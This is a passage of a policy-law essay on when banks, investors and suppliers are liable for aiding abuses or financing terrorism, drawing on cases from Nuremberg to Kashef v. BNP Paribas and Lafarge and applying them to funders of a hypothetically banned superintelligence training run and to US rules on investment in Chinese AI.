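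Critics thought Norway had made an exception for large companies. *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that a large enough company was now "effectively shielded from divestment, regardless of its conduct". It also suggested that the government feared companies would be excluded over social media and AI. Stoltenberg's public explanation was about Israel, so the suggestion about AI is the centre's inference.

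The Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund 2026*, a policy paper for parliament, warned that other countries might see the fund as an instrument of Norwegian foreign policy. According to a report for the Norwegian Confederation of Trade Unions (LO) (2026), Stoltenberg assured LO that a new framework from 2027 would rest on the UN and OECD standards for responsible business.

The committee, led by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, reported on 15 October 2026. It proposed that Norges Bank should normally try to change a company's behaviour first, and exclude the company only if that failed. The Council would still assess ethical risks but would no longer recommend what to do about them, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). Tollersrud adds that the Council's advice would no longer be published, but the bank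 would still have to explain each exclusion. The committee would also let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases, according to Tveitdal's *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026).

The fund has long excluded companies that help to make nuclear weapons. The committee's most disputed proposal would allow it to invest in those based in the United States, Britain and France, three allies of Norway that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Stoltenberg called it a "paradox" that a NATO member's pension fund could not own the companies behind NATO's nuclear deterrent. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reported that the Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes the government needs for its budget, condemned the idea, while the right-wing Progress Party welcomed it. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said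 that the government would make its own proposal after a public consultation.

Norway can make this change because it never joined the nuclear weapons ban, so its policy on those companies is a political choice. It has less freedom with landmines. The lawyers who advised the government in 2002 thought even a small holding in a mine producer could breach the Mine Ban Treaty, which parliament cannot suspend by a vote.

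The same would be true if Norway joined a ban on superintelligence with a similar assistance clause. Alphabet and Microsoft develop frontier AI, and Amazon is one of OpenAI's largest investors. If their work fell within the ban, the 2002 reasoning could require the fund to sell its shares in all three, which the government acted to avoid in 2025. A Norwegian government would have a strong reason to settle whether ordinary shareholdings count as assistance before it signed, either in the treaty or in an interpretive statement.

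## Banks and suppliers accused of aiding abuses

A court can hold a private bank responsible for what its borrower does, even though the loan is not an act of the bank's home state. Prosecutors and victims have brought such cases since the 1940s, mostly against companies that did business with violent governments. Judges have disagreed about what state of mind makes a helper liable, and about whether money is too general a form of help to count.

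### Rasche and Flick at Nuremberg

After the main Nuremberg trial, American military tribunals tried bankers and industrialists who had worked with the Nazi government. One was Karl Rasche, a leading executive of Dresdner Bank, which lent large sums to businesses run by the SS, the organisation in charge of the concentration camps. These businesses used prisoners as slave labour. In April 1949 the tribunal found that Rasche knew about the slave labour, reasoning that bankers do not make such large loans without learning what they are for, but it did not convict him for the loans. The judges compared a bank to a merchant selling any other commodity, and wrote that such a loan might be immoral but "can hardly be said to be a crime".

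Friedrich Flick owned steel and coal companies and belonged to a group of businessmen known as the Circle of Friends of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. Flick's side gave Himmler about 100,000 Reichsmarks a year. In December 1947 another tribunal convicted Flick of supporting the SS, using slave labour and committing plunder. The judges had no doubt that some of the money had helped maintain the SS, and thought it "immaterial whether it was spent on salaries or for lethal gas".

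Dresdner Bank also gave money to Himmler's fund on Rasche's recommendation. The tribunal did not convict Rasche for those gifts either, because it found no proof that he knew Himmler would use the money unlawfully. The result for the gifts therefore depended on what Rasche knew, whereas even proven knowledge was not enough to convict him for the loans.

The difference between the recipients explains the two outcomes better than the difference in motive does. Flick gave to the SS itself, which the main Nuremberg tribunal had declared a criminal organisation, while Rasche's bank lent to businesses that the SS owned. Any payment to an organisation devoted to crime supports crime, whatever the money buys. The distinction is weak, though, because slave labour was central to how Rasche's borrowers operated. As for motive, a lender has an ordinary commercial reason to pay that a donor lacks, but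 Flick had a selfish reason too, since the tribunal accepted that he had joined Himmler's circle partly as a kind of insurance. The two panels did not bind each other, and Rasche's judges remarked that nobody had shown them a ruling that such loans were illegal.

In March 1946, a British military court in Hamburg sentenced Bruno Tesch and his deputy to death because their firm had supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz. The gas was a common pesticide, and they had sold it on commercial terms. Both men claimed not to know that the SS was killing people with it, but the court did not believe them.

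### Purpose or knowledge: the Talisman case

Most of the later cases come from the United States, where victims relied on the Alien Tort Statute. This 1789 law lets foreigners sue in federal court over wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". Lower courts started using it for human rights claims in 1980, and plaintiffs began to sue companies for aiding governments that tortured or killed people.

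Talisman Energy, a Canadian company, owned a quarter of an oil consortium in Sudan from 1998 to 2003. Sudanese plaintiffs accused it of helping the government drive civilians out of the oil regions. The consortium built roads and improved airstrips that the army used, and Talisman's payments to the government added to the country's military budget. Talisman knew about the government's attacks on civilians.

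In October 2009 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled for Talisman. It held that a helper must act with the purpose of furthering the abuse, and that knowledge alone is not enough. A court may infer purpose from the circumstances, but the judges saw nothing to suggest that Talisman wanted the attacks. They worried that a knowledge standard would let private plaintiffs impose embargoes on countries where the US government had chosen to allow trade.

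The court took this standard from international criminal law, but that law is less clear than the ruling implied. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, an accomplice must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda required only knowledge, as did the judges who convicted Tesch. American appeals courts are also split. The court in Richmond followed Talisman in 2011, while those in Washington (2011) and San Francisco (2023) required only knowledge.

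Talisman's shareholders wanted oil revenue and would presumably have been equally satisfied earning it without attacks on villages, so the purpose standard protected the company however much it knew.

### Money or tools: the apartheid litigation

South African victims of apartheid sued banks, carmakers and computer companies that had done business with the white minority government. In April 2009, six months before the Talisman ruling, Judge Shira Scheindlin in New York applied a knowledge standard and sorted the defendants by what they had supplied.

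She dismissed the claims against the banks Barclays and UBS, which had financed the government. She reasoned that money is a general resource that a borrower can use for anything, so a commercial loan is too far removed from the crime. She let claims proceed against IBM over computer systems allegedly designed to register people by race and strip black South Africans of their citizenship. She allowed claims over vehicles only where the companies had allegedly adapted the vehicles for the security forces, since selling the police an ordinary car was not enough. Later rulings limited the statute to conduct closely connected with the United States and ended the litigation without a trial.

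Scheindlin based the distinction largely on the cases of Rasche, a banker who had supplied money, and Tesch, a merchant who had supplied a means of killing. But Zyklon B was a pesticide widely used against lice, and Tesch's firm had not designed it for murder. Tesch was convicted because he knew how this customer used it. It is hard to see why a loan should be treated differently if the lender knows how the borrower will use it.

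The distinction makes more sense as a rule about evidence. A custom-built registration system is evidence of what its maker knew and how the product would contribute to the abuse, while a general loan is evidence of neither. A loan earmarked for building that system is evidence of both, so it should count just as supplying the system does. In AI, a standard chip resembles the ordinary car, while a data centre designed for one prohibited training run resembles IBM's alleged system, whether the helper builds the data centre or pays for it.

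### When a statute has to mention helpers

Courts must also decide whether the law allows a victim to sue a helper at all. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), a bank acted as trustee for the holders of $26 million of bonds. It agreed to delay an independent review of the land that secured them, and the issuer then defaulted. Investors accused the bank of aiding securities fraud. The Supreme Court ruled for the bank by five votes to four, because the securities fraud statute did not mention aiding and abetting. Congress has no general rule that victims may sue those who help someone break a federal law, so it has to allow such claims in each statute.

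In criminal law, by contrast, a general federal statute makes it a crime to aid any federal crime. If Congress made it a crime to train a superintelligent system and also let victims sue the developer, prosecutors could charge an intentional accomplice without further legislation. Victims could not sue the investors under the same act unless Congress had also authorized such suits.

Congress allowed civil suits for aiding and abetting terrorism in a 2016 law, which the Supreme Court interpreted in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). An Islamic State gunman had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, alleging that the companies knew the group used their services and had not done enough to remove it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim.

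The 2016 law covers anyone who aids an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The justices interpreted that phrase using *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a woman kept the books for her partner, a burglar who killed a homeowner. The court held her liable for the killing, although she had not known of it, because she had knowingly helped run the burglary business for years. It listed six factors to weigh: the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relationship with the wrongdoer, the helper's state of mind, and how long the help lasted.

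Courts applying this test consider knowledge together with how substantial the help was, so someone who gives a great deal of direct help can be liable on weaker proof of intent. Someone whose help is remote can be liable only if they meant it to further the wrong. The platforms had treated Islamic State like billions of other users. Google allegedly also shared advertising revenue with the group, but the complaint did not give the amount, which the Court noted could have been as little as $50.

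### Cisco v. Doe

On 23 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al.* ended aiding-and-abetting suits under the Alien Tort Statute. The plaintiffs practised Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned by the Chinese government. They accused the technology company Cisco of designing and building a surveillance system to find Falun Gong members, whom officials then tortured. Cisco had allegedly promised in its marketing to tailor the system to the campaign against Falun Gong. By Scheindlin's reasoning, this was about as strong a case as plaintiffs could bring against a supplier.

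By six votes to three, the Court held that judges may not create any new right to sue under the statute, so it never decided whether Cisco had aided torture. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that this power belongs to Congress, and that suits about foreign governments' abuses nearly always affect foreign policy. In 2004 the Court had left room for a few new claims, but it had never approved one. Victims can now use the statute only for the three wrongs that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, attacks on ambassadors, and violations of safe conduct (a promise of protected passage). The majority reasoned that since victims cannot sue for torture under the statute, they cannot sue for aiding it.

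One plaintiff, an American citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which lets a victim sue anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. Eight justices agreed that this wording does not cover helpers. Six of them relied on Central Bank and considered it "enough to settle the issue" that the act does not mention aiding and abetting. Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan agreed with the result but objected that a statute need not contain particular "magic words" to cover helpers.

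Sonia Sotomayor dissented on both points, and Kagan and Jackson joined her on the Alien Tort Statute. She pointed out that Cisco had not disputed that international law recognises liability for aiding these abuses. She saw little danger to foreign policy, because Congress and the president had condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong and China had filed no objection.

The split over purpose and knowledge no longer matters for new suits under the Alien Tort Statute, but the ruling does not settle it for any other law. According to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026), the ruling may also reduce the large settlements that companies used to pay. It left ordinary tort claims under state and foreign law in place, and the largest recent verdict against a bank came from such a claim.

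### Kashef v. BNP Paribas: banking for Sudan

In October 2025 a federal jury in New York found the French bank BNP Paribas liable for helping Sudan's government commit human rights abuses between 1997 and 2011. The jury awarded three refugees, Entesar Osman Kashef, Abulgasim Suleman Abdalla and Turjuman Adam, a total of $20.75 million, according to Hoodline (2026). The three belong to a class of more than 20,000 refugees, according to ECCHR (2026), a human rights law organisation in Berlin. Awards of the same average size to 20,000 people would total about $138 billion. However, BNP Paribas stresses in *Sudan Litigation* (2025) that the verdict covers only three people and that the judge plans to try other claims individually.

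This was the government that Talisman dealt with, and the money again came largely from oil. The United States had imposed a near-total trade embargo on Sudan in 1997, so Sudan needed a bank that would give it access to dollars. *Entesar Osman Kashef, et al. v. BNP Paribas SA, et al* (Nathan, 2021), a ruling by the judge then in charge of the case, set out the refugees' allegations. They said BNP became the government's main bank, removed Sudanese names from payment records, and sent money through other banks to hide where it came from. Senior bank officials allegedly called the business a "dirty little secret". The refugees also said that the resulting revenue exceeded Sudan's military budget and that military spending rose tenfold. The army then allegedly attacked civilians in oil-rich areas, which gave the government more oil to sell through BNP.

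BNP had already pleaded guilty in 2014 to violating US sanctions against Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and paid almost $9 billion. But breaking an embargo is an offence against the US government, so the refugees had to prove separately that the bank was responsible for their injuries.

They sued in 2016 under state tort law. One of their lawyers later explained that the Supreme Court had made it hard to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, so "I framed it as just a garden variety tort". The trial court dismissed the case in 2018, partly because it thought American judges should not rule on the official acts of a foreign government. The Second Circuit reversed that decision.

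### Why Swiss law governed, and what it required

The trial court chose Swiss law over the laws of New York and Sudan because almost all of the bank's relevant conduct took place at its subsidiary in Geneva, which gave Switzerland the greatest interest in the case.

Article 50(1) of the Swiss Code of Obligations makes people who cause damage together, "whether as instigator, perpetrator or accomplice", jointly liable for it. Each side hired a Swiss law professor, and the two agreed on three requirements for accomplice liability. The main perpetrator must have committed an unlawful act. The accomplice must have consciously helped and known, or been in a position to know, that the help contributed to the act. The help must also have been a "natural and adequate cause" of the harm.

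The professors disagreed about the word "consciously". The bank's expert, Vito Roberto, thought it meant deliberately, so knowledge alone would not be enough. The plaintiffs' expert, Franz Werro, thought carelessness was enough. Nathan sided with Werro and relied on the Swiss decisions themselves. In one of them, drunken soldiers held a shooting contest in a hotel garden and a bullet hit a guest in the eye. The Swiss court held the innkeeper jointly liable although he might not have known about the contest. Roberto also argued that the help must be substantial, but conceded that Swiss courts had not stated such a requirement.

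Natural cause means that, without the help, the harm would not have happened at the same time, in the same way or on the same scale. The plaintiffs therefore had to show only that BNP's financing had made the abuses worse, not that Sudan would have been peaceful without it. Adequate cause limits this to results that can reasonably be attributed to the helper, which depends partly on whether they were foreseeable.

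BNP cited a Swiss decision that an internet provider was not liable for its customers' copyright infringement. Nathan replied that the provider had offered a legal, automated service to the general public, while BNP had a direct and illegal relationship with one client. American courts had also dismissed claims against banks that served Sudan or Iran over attacks by terrorist groups those governments supported. In BNP's case, the bank's own client had committed the abuses.

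Judge Alvin Hellerstein told the jury that BNP could be liable if it "knew or should have known" that its services contributed to the abuses, even if it did not intend or want them. The jury also had to find it reasonably foreseeable that its services would make abuses more likely or more intense, and so harm the plaintiffs.

The table applies four standards to two hypothetical banks. Both lend to a government that attacks civilians, and both want only the interest.

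| Standard | Where a court applied it | A bank that knows its loans pay for attacks | A bank that should have known but did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Talisman (2009) | Not liable | Not liable |
| Knowledge | Apartheid litigation (2009) | Liable only if the help is close enough to the crime; Scheindlin excluded general loans | Not liable |
| Knowing and substantial assistance, weighed together | Taamneh (2023) | Liable if the help is large and direct enough | Not liable |
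| Knew or should have known | Kashef (2025) | Liable if the loans foreseeably worsened the harm | Liable on the same condition |

### The appeal and the Swiss government's objections

Hellerstein cleared the verdict for an immediate appeal on 7 January 2026, according to Polkes, Matsuoka and Gordon (2026), in *BNP Paribas Case Could Upend Global Banking Norms*. On 22 May, BNP asked the Second Circuit to reverse the verdict, as Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Asks Appeals Court to Toss Sudan Abuse Verdict* (2026) reported. A week later, the US and Swiss governments filed briefs supporting the appeal.

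The Government of Switzerland (2026) argued in its brief that the bank had done nothing unlawful in Geneva. Switzerland had banned arms sales to Sudan and frozen some people's assets, but had left ordinary trade open to avoid hurting civilians. The Swiss financial regulator had investigated BNP and found no sign that it broke Swiss sanctions. The jury heard about the bank's guilty plea in the United States but not this evidence, which Hellerstein had excluded. The Swiss government called the outcome a form of liability "that no Swiss court would ever recognize".

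It also disputed the trial court's account of Swiss tort law. In its view, Article 50(1) only divides responsibility between people already liable under Article 41, the general rule on unlawful damage, so an accomplice can't be liable unless the main perpetrator could be too. Hon (2026), in *Kashef v. BNP Paribas*, explains that the bank uses this to argue that it cannot be liable because Sudan's government could not be held liable in Switzerland. Before the trial, the Swiss ambassador had told Hellerstein that an accomplice must give wilful and substantial help with the particular act that injured the plaintiff, but Hellerstein was not persuaded.

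Civitas Maxima (2026), a Swiss group that represents war crimes victims, answered in a joint brief with ECCHR and others on 28 August. According to ECCHR's summary, they argued that banking and sanctions rules are only part of Swiss law. Swiss criminal law also forbids helping with international crimes, including by financing them, and Swiss prosecutors and courts have applied it. Four African rights organisations supported the plaintiffs in a separate brief, according to their lawyers at Berger Montague (2026). In a statement two days later, BNP Paribas (2026) said the plaintiffs' side had added nothing new and it would soon file its reply. There was no sign of a ruling from the Second Circuit by early December 2026.

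Civitas Maxima's point about criminal law is a good answer to the claim that complying with sanctions made the banking lawful, because a permit to trade in grain does not authorize helping with murder. But the point does not fully support the verdict, because complicity under Swiss criminal law requires intent or the knowing acceptance of a risk. BNP's officials may well have met that standard, but the jury could have found the bank liable for carelessness alone.

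The Swiss decisions that Nathan quoted on carelessness in tort law favour the plaintiffs. The Swiss government's contrary view deserves weight, though the Supreme Court held in 2018 that a foreign government's account of its own law does not bind American judges. The bank's most promising complaint may be that jurors were told the transactions were illegal in the United States but were kept from learning that the Swiss regulator had found no breach. That is hard to defend in a case governed by Swiss law. If the Second Circuit agreed, it could order a new trial without deciding when a bank becomes an accomplice.

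### Can an ordinary service be complicity?

Four American banking associations also supported BNP, in a brief attached to SIFMA's *Motion Information Statement*. They argue that banks process so many payments that customers will inevitably misuse some of them. They add that if a bank were liable whenever a client foreseeably spent money on abuses, serving any violent government would make it responsible for everything that government did. The associations quote the warning in Taamneh against making "mostly passive actors like banks" liable for their customers' crimes. They predict that banks would leave war zones, where people badly need them, and that foreign banks would avoid the dollar.

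These harms are real, though the associations have an obvious interest in stressing them. The risk is greatest under the careless-helper standard the jury applied. A bank that finances food imports into a country at war almost certainly knows about the war, and its financing may be keeping people alive.

But the plaintiffs alleged that for a decade BNP was the main bank of a government that it knew was attacking civilians, and that it disguised transactions because the United States had banned them. A letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay a seller once goods have shipped) is an ordinary product, but calling it that leaves out the client, the amount and the effort to conceal the transaction. Halberstam's bookkeeper did ordinary paperwork too. The associations are right that a routine service should not be enough by itself, but they go too far if they mean that it can never be substantial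 assistance.

Taamneh allows this middle position, because courts applying it weigh knowledge together with the size and directness of the help. On the facts alleged, BNP could plausibly have been liable even under that test, although the plaintiffs would have had to connect its banking more closely to the attacks that injured them. BNP would almost certainly have won under Talisman's purpose standard, because nothing suggests that it wanted anyone attacked.

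If the law made training a frontier model a wrong, investors in AI would find it hard to deny knowing what they had funded, as a bank in wartime Sudan did. Developers' plans are public, so a knowledge standard would exclude very few shareholders. The limits on liability would have to come from how much each investor contributed and how directly. The suits against Microsoft and Google over other companies' chatbots may depend on the same questions.

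## Terrorist financing: paying as a crime in itself

Prosecutors in a terrorist financing case do not have to connect the money to any attack, because the payment is itself the crime. The refugees who sued BNP Paribas, by contrast, had to prove that Sudan's government had abused them and that the bank's services had contributed to the abuse. Many countries' terrorist financing laws follow the *1999 International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism*, which governments drafted because earlier treaties did not "expressly address such financing". A ban on superintelligence could likewise make financing its development a crime in itself, instead of relying on an assistance clause.

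### What Article 2 forbids

Under Article 2 of the convention, "any person" commits an offence by wilfully and unlawfully providing or collecting funds for certain violent acts. A collector can be guilty before passing the money on. The offence covers funds provided or collected "directly or indirectly", so paying through a middleman is no defence. The article sets no minimum amount.

The violent acts fall into two groups. The first consists of offences under nine older treaties listed in an annex. These treaties cover subjects such as hijacking, hostage-taking, bombing and the misuse of nuclear material. The second group covers any other act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or pressure a government.

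The funder must either intend the money to pay for such acts or know that it will. The convention therefore avoids the dispute over purpose and knowledge that decided the Talisman case. Knowing that some of the money will go to violence is enough, since the article covers funds for use "in full or in part". However, the knowledge must concern the acts and not just the group. Someone who gives €10,000 to an armed group's clinic, believing that all of it will buy medicine, does not commit the offence as Article 2 defines it.

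Financing terrorism is a crime even if nobody carries out an attack or spends the money on preparing one. Attempting to finance terrorism is also an offence, and so is being an accomplice to it. A banker who knowingly arranges a donor's transfer could therefore be guilty as the donor's accomplice, even if the group never uses the money.

A separate financing offence would be useful in an AI ban, which would aim to stop people from building a system that does not yet exist. An ordinary accomplice can be guilty only if somebody commits or attempts the principal act. Under a financing offence, prosecutors could charge an investor who knowingly paid for a banned training run, even if the run had not started.

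### Ukraine v. Russia: are weapons "funds"?

Ukraine sued Russia in 2017, accusing it of failing to stop the financing of armed groups in eastern Ukraine. It said that Russian officials and private citizens had supplied the groups with money, training and weapons, including the missile system that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. Much of the case therefore depended on whether weapons count as funds.

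Article 1 defines funds as "assets of every kind, whether tangible or intangible, movable or immovable". The International Court of Justice (2024) rejected Ukraine's argument that this includes weapons. The definition's examples, such as shares, bonds and bank credits, are all financial, and other articles deal with bank secrecy and moving cash across borders. The drafting history also suggested that the negotiators were worried about the money groups use to buy weapons, rather than the weapons themselves.

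The Court concluded that "funds" means resources provided or collected for their monetary value. Gold, oil, artwork, cryptocurrency and land can qualify, but weapons and training camps do not. According to International Law Blog's *Narrow interpretation of the term funds* (2024), this reading undoubtedly affected the outcome, along with other factors. In a harsher commentary, Verfassungsblog (2024) accused the Court of several legal errors and of avoiding fact-finding.

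The opening words of the definition support Ukraine's reading, but the rest of the treaty supports the Court's. Awkwardly, under the Court's reading, a person who gives a group a million euros to buy a missile launcher commits the offence, but a person who gives it the launcher does not, though other laws may forbid giving the launcher.

An AI ban that borrowed the same definition would have a similar gap. If a chipmaker supplied processors for a banned training run in return for shares, the processors would be the means of carrying out the banned act, so they would probably not count as funds, although cash to buy them would. To close this gap, drafters would need to mention computing power explicitly.

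The Court also said that judges may infer that funders knew what their money was for if the recipient was notorious for terrorist acts, for example because a UN body had described it as terrorist. One country's use of that label is not enough on its own. The Court did not have enough evidence to call the groups in this case notorious, so Ukraine had to show what the individual funders knew.

According to the International Court of Justice's *The Court delivers its Judgment in the case* (2024), the judges found by thirteen votes to two that Russia had failed to investigate people whom Ukraine had accused of financing terrorism. They rejected Ukraine's other claims about financing by ten votes to five.

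The convention also does not cover financing by a state as such. A state must prevent and punish the offence, including when its own officials commit it, but it does not breach the convention merely because an official does so. An assistance clause covers a state's own financing but does not directly cover private financing, so a treaty meant to cover both a sovereign wealth fund and a private bank would need both an assistance clause and a financing offence.

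### Lafarge in Syria

Lafarge, a French cement maker now owned by the Swiss group Holcim, had invested about $680 million in a plant at Jalabiya in northern Syria, according to Global Cement (2026). As the civil war spread, Lafarge evacuated its foreign staff but kept the plant running with Syrian employees until Islamic State captured it in September 2014.

On 13 April 2026, a Paris court convicted Lafarge and eight people of financing terrorism. The payments totalled €5,593,897, according to the court's summary (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, *16e chambre correctionnelle*, 2026). They went to Islamic State, the Nusra Front and Ahrar al-Sham, another armed group. Some were "security" payments that let staff and materials pass through the area. The total also included fees for middlemen, tolls that Lafarge's customers paid, and purchases from suppliers that the groups controlled.

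Lafarge's purchases of raw materials show that financing can include paying for goods, as well as gifts, loans and investments. A similar offence in an AI ban could apply to a developer's customers as well as its investors, if they knew the developer would spend their money on banned work.

The court found that Lafarge paid only to keep the plant open "at all costs" and to hold on to the Syrian market until the war ended, according to *An unprecedented verdict* (Kiefer and Lavite, 2026). It held that it was enough for the defendants to know that the groups would use the money at least partly for terrorism, even if they did not share the groups' ideology. Kiefer and Lavite work for Sherpa and ECCHR, which filed the original complaint together with eleven former employees.

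Lafarge's side also argued that the groups had extorted the money. The judges replied that the company could have closed the plant and that its emails showed no sign of extortion. According to JusticeInfo's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), the company even gained from the deals, which helped to keep out Turkish competitors. The court also rejected the claim that French intelligence had influenced the decision to stay. It found that nobody had asked Lafarge to remain in Syria for intelligence purposes, and that such a request would not have been a defence anyway.

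Gide's *Jugement Lafarge* (2026), a commentary by a French business law firm, objects that the court reduced the mental element of the crime to nothing, so that prosecutors now need to show little more than that money reached a terrorist organisation. This exaggerates in the case of Islamic State, because the defendants knew whom they were paying and the International Court of Justice allows knowledge to be inferred from a group's notoriety.

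The criticism is stronger for Ahrar al-Sham. Arab News' *French cement maker Lafarge found guilty of financing jihadists in Syria* (2026) notes that the EU had listed the other two groups as terrorist. The sanctions charge concerned only those two. The Paris court held that a group can be terrorist without being on any international list. That may be right, but it leaves a company to judge for itself which armed groups in a civil war it may pay.

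### The parent company, its lenders and the penalties

Lafarge's lawyers argued that the Syrian subsidiary had made the payments and was a separate company. The court found that the parent controlled the subsidiary's strategy and operations and had kept it running with loans. It also found that the parent's chief executive, Bruno Lafont, had known about the payments and let the plant keep operating.

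Global Cement reports that the French Development Agency and the European Investment Bank agreed in March 2013 to refinance the subsidiary's debts, and suggests that they may have funded terrorist groups indirectly. Neither lender was among the nine defendants. To convict such a lender, prosecutors would have to prove that it knew some of its money would reach the groups and pay for terrorist acts. Knowing that the borrower had a factory in a war zone would not be enough.

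The court fined Lafarge €1.125 million for financing terrorism, the maximum the law allowed and about a fifth of what the groups had received. Lafarge and four former executives must also jointly pay €4.57 million for breaking sanctions. The prison terms, which ranged from eighteen months to seven years, were probably a greater deterrent. Lafont received six years and Christian Herrault, the former deputy who oversaw Syria, received five, and both went to prison the same day.

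All the defendants had appealed by 28 April. On 26 May the appeal court released Lafont and Herrault under supervision, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Demandes de mise en liberté dans le dossier de financement du terrorisme* (2026). The court considered only whether the two men needed to stay in prison before the appeal, so its decision is not evidence of whether the convictions will stand. It appears not to have ruled on the appeals by early December 2026.

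The court refused to let the former employees join the case as victims, and it also refused survivors of the 2015 Paris attacks and victims' relatives. French case law treats terrorist financing as an offence against the general interest only, so individuals cannot claim to be its victims. This is a fairly natural result, because the crime requires no attack. If a legislature wanted people injured by a banned AI system to be able to sue its funders, it would have to provide for that separately.

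### Financing compared with complicity

French investigating judges are still examining whether Lafarge was also complicit in crimes against humanity by Islamic State. Appeal judges in Paris struck out that charge in 2019, but France's highest court overruled them in September 2021 and confirmed the charge in January 2024 (Kingsley Napley, 2024). The high court's rulings allowed the investigation to continue but did not decide whether Lafarge was guilty.

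In 2021 France's highest court said that a company can be complicit if it knowingly pays millions of dollars to "an organization whose purpose is exclusively criminal", even for business reasons, in a statement reproduced by the campaign website Mines and Communities. The court thus rejected a purpose standard for complicity, as the Paris trial court later did for financing, though the two charges still require different proof.

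| What prosecutors must prove | Financing terrorism | Complicity in crimes against humanity |
|---|---|---|
| The principal act | Nothing; no attack need occur | Somebody committed the crimes |
| What the payment did | It provided funds, whatever the recipient did with them | It made the crimes easier to prepare or commit |
| What the payer knew | The recipient would use at least some of the money for terrorist acts | The recipient was committing such crimes or was about to |
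| Lafarge's position in late 2026 | Convicted, with an appeal pending | Under investigation |

The words "exclusively criminal" limit the 2021 statement to recipients devoted to crime, as the SS was in Flick's case. An AI developer that trained a banned model would probably also have lawful products. Prosecutors who accused its investors of complicity would then have to show that the money contributed to the banned training. For a financing offence, they would still have to prove what the investors knew about how the money would be used, but not how it was actually used.

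### Resolution 1540: a duty for every state

The UN Security Council can impose a similar duty on all UN members without waiting for them to join a treaty. Its Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, requires every state to forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also forbid anyone to "assist or finance" these activities. The resolution includes the words "in particular for terrorist purposes", which describe the Council's main concern but do not limit the duty to terrorism.

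The resolution mentions both financing and assistance, so nobody has to argue about whether assistance includes financing. But this is weak evidence that "assistance" excludes financing in the disarmament treaties, since drafters often add a word to remove doubt.

The resolution would need important changes before it could serve as a model for AI. It defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the relevant activity. Under that definition, a government could exempt a company, and so its investors, from a resolution on superintelligence by authorising the company's work. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, could also each veto such a resolution.

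### Forbidden recipients and checks by banks

A financing offence can be enforced only if people can tell which payments are illegal. The 1999 convention defines the forbidden acts, while governments and the UN publish lists of terrorist groups and their members. A bank can compare a customer's name with a list in seconds, but it can rarely tell how the customer will use the money.

The convention therefore relies heavily on banks. Article 18 requires states to make financial institutions identify their customers, watch for unusual transactions and report any they suspect involve crime. States must also consider requiring banks to keep records for at least five years. Article 8 requires states to have ways to find and freeze the funds, and Article 12 bars them from citing bank secrecy to refuse another state's request for help with an investigation.

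The largest AI developers would be easier to identify than terrorist groups, because they publish their names and raise money openly, whereas terrorist groups often hide behind charities or front companies. But a bank could not tell from a developer's identity or payment records whether the developer's next training run would be illegal. A purchase of ten thousand chips looks the same in those records whether the buyer intends to train a banned model or run a permitted one.

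Governments could avoid that problem by listing companies that it is illegal to fund, but a list would cut off money for those companies' lawful work. Someone would also have to compile and update the list, and Belgium apparently never published one for cluster munitions. The alternative is to define the forbidden work and make funders find out what they are paying for, as the United States does with some investment in Chinese AI.

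## The US rule that already bans some investment in Chinese AI

Since 2 January 2025, the United States has banned its citizens and companies from making certain investments in Chinese AI developers. Under this rule (31 CFR Part 850), buying shares in a developer can be illegal because of the size of a training run it carries out. The U.S. Treasury (2024) issued the rule under an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in August 2023.

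The rule is meant to stop American investment from strengthening China's military, intelligence, surveillance and hacking capabilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also said that such measures "preserve America's technological leadership", according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). A Chinese laboratory breaks no American law merely by training a large model, and an American company may train the same model at home with American investors' money. The rule is therefore not evidence that the government considers frontier AI too dangerous to fund, but it is useful here because its drafters had to decide which AI work investors may not finance and what investors must find out first.

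### Who may not invest, and in which companies

The rule binds every "U.S. person", which means American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, entities organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. A foreign subsidiary is not a US person, but its American parent must take "all reasonable steps" to stop it from making an investment the parent could not legally make. A parent is an entity that holds more than half the votes, or that runs a foreign fund as its general partner or investment adviser. An American executive at a foreign company may not approve a prohibited investment, but can comply by taking no part in the decision.

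The rule applies only to investments in a "covered foreign person", which is usually a Chinese company that does one of the listed kinds of work in AI, semiconductors or quantum computing. Companies in Hong Kong and Macau count as Chinese. So does a company based anywhere else if the Chinese government controls it, or if Chinese people and companies together hold at least half of its shares or votes. A holding company that does no AI work can also be covered if it has a stake in a covered developer and that stake accounts for more than half of the holding company's revenue, profit, capital spending or operating costs.

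The rule applies however small a part of the company's business the listed work is. If a Chinese retailer has a small laboratory that trains a model above the rule's limit, an American fund may not buy private shares in the retailer, even if the contract reserves the money for new shops. The Belgian and Dutch weapons laws also cover the whole company, but they make an exception for unrelated projects. The American rule has no such exception, although Treasury can exempt an investment it considers to be in the national interest.

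### The limits on computing power

The rule classifies AI developers partly by how much computing power they use to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The rule also counts operations on whole numbers, so a laboratory can't get under a limit by switching to those.

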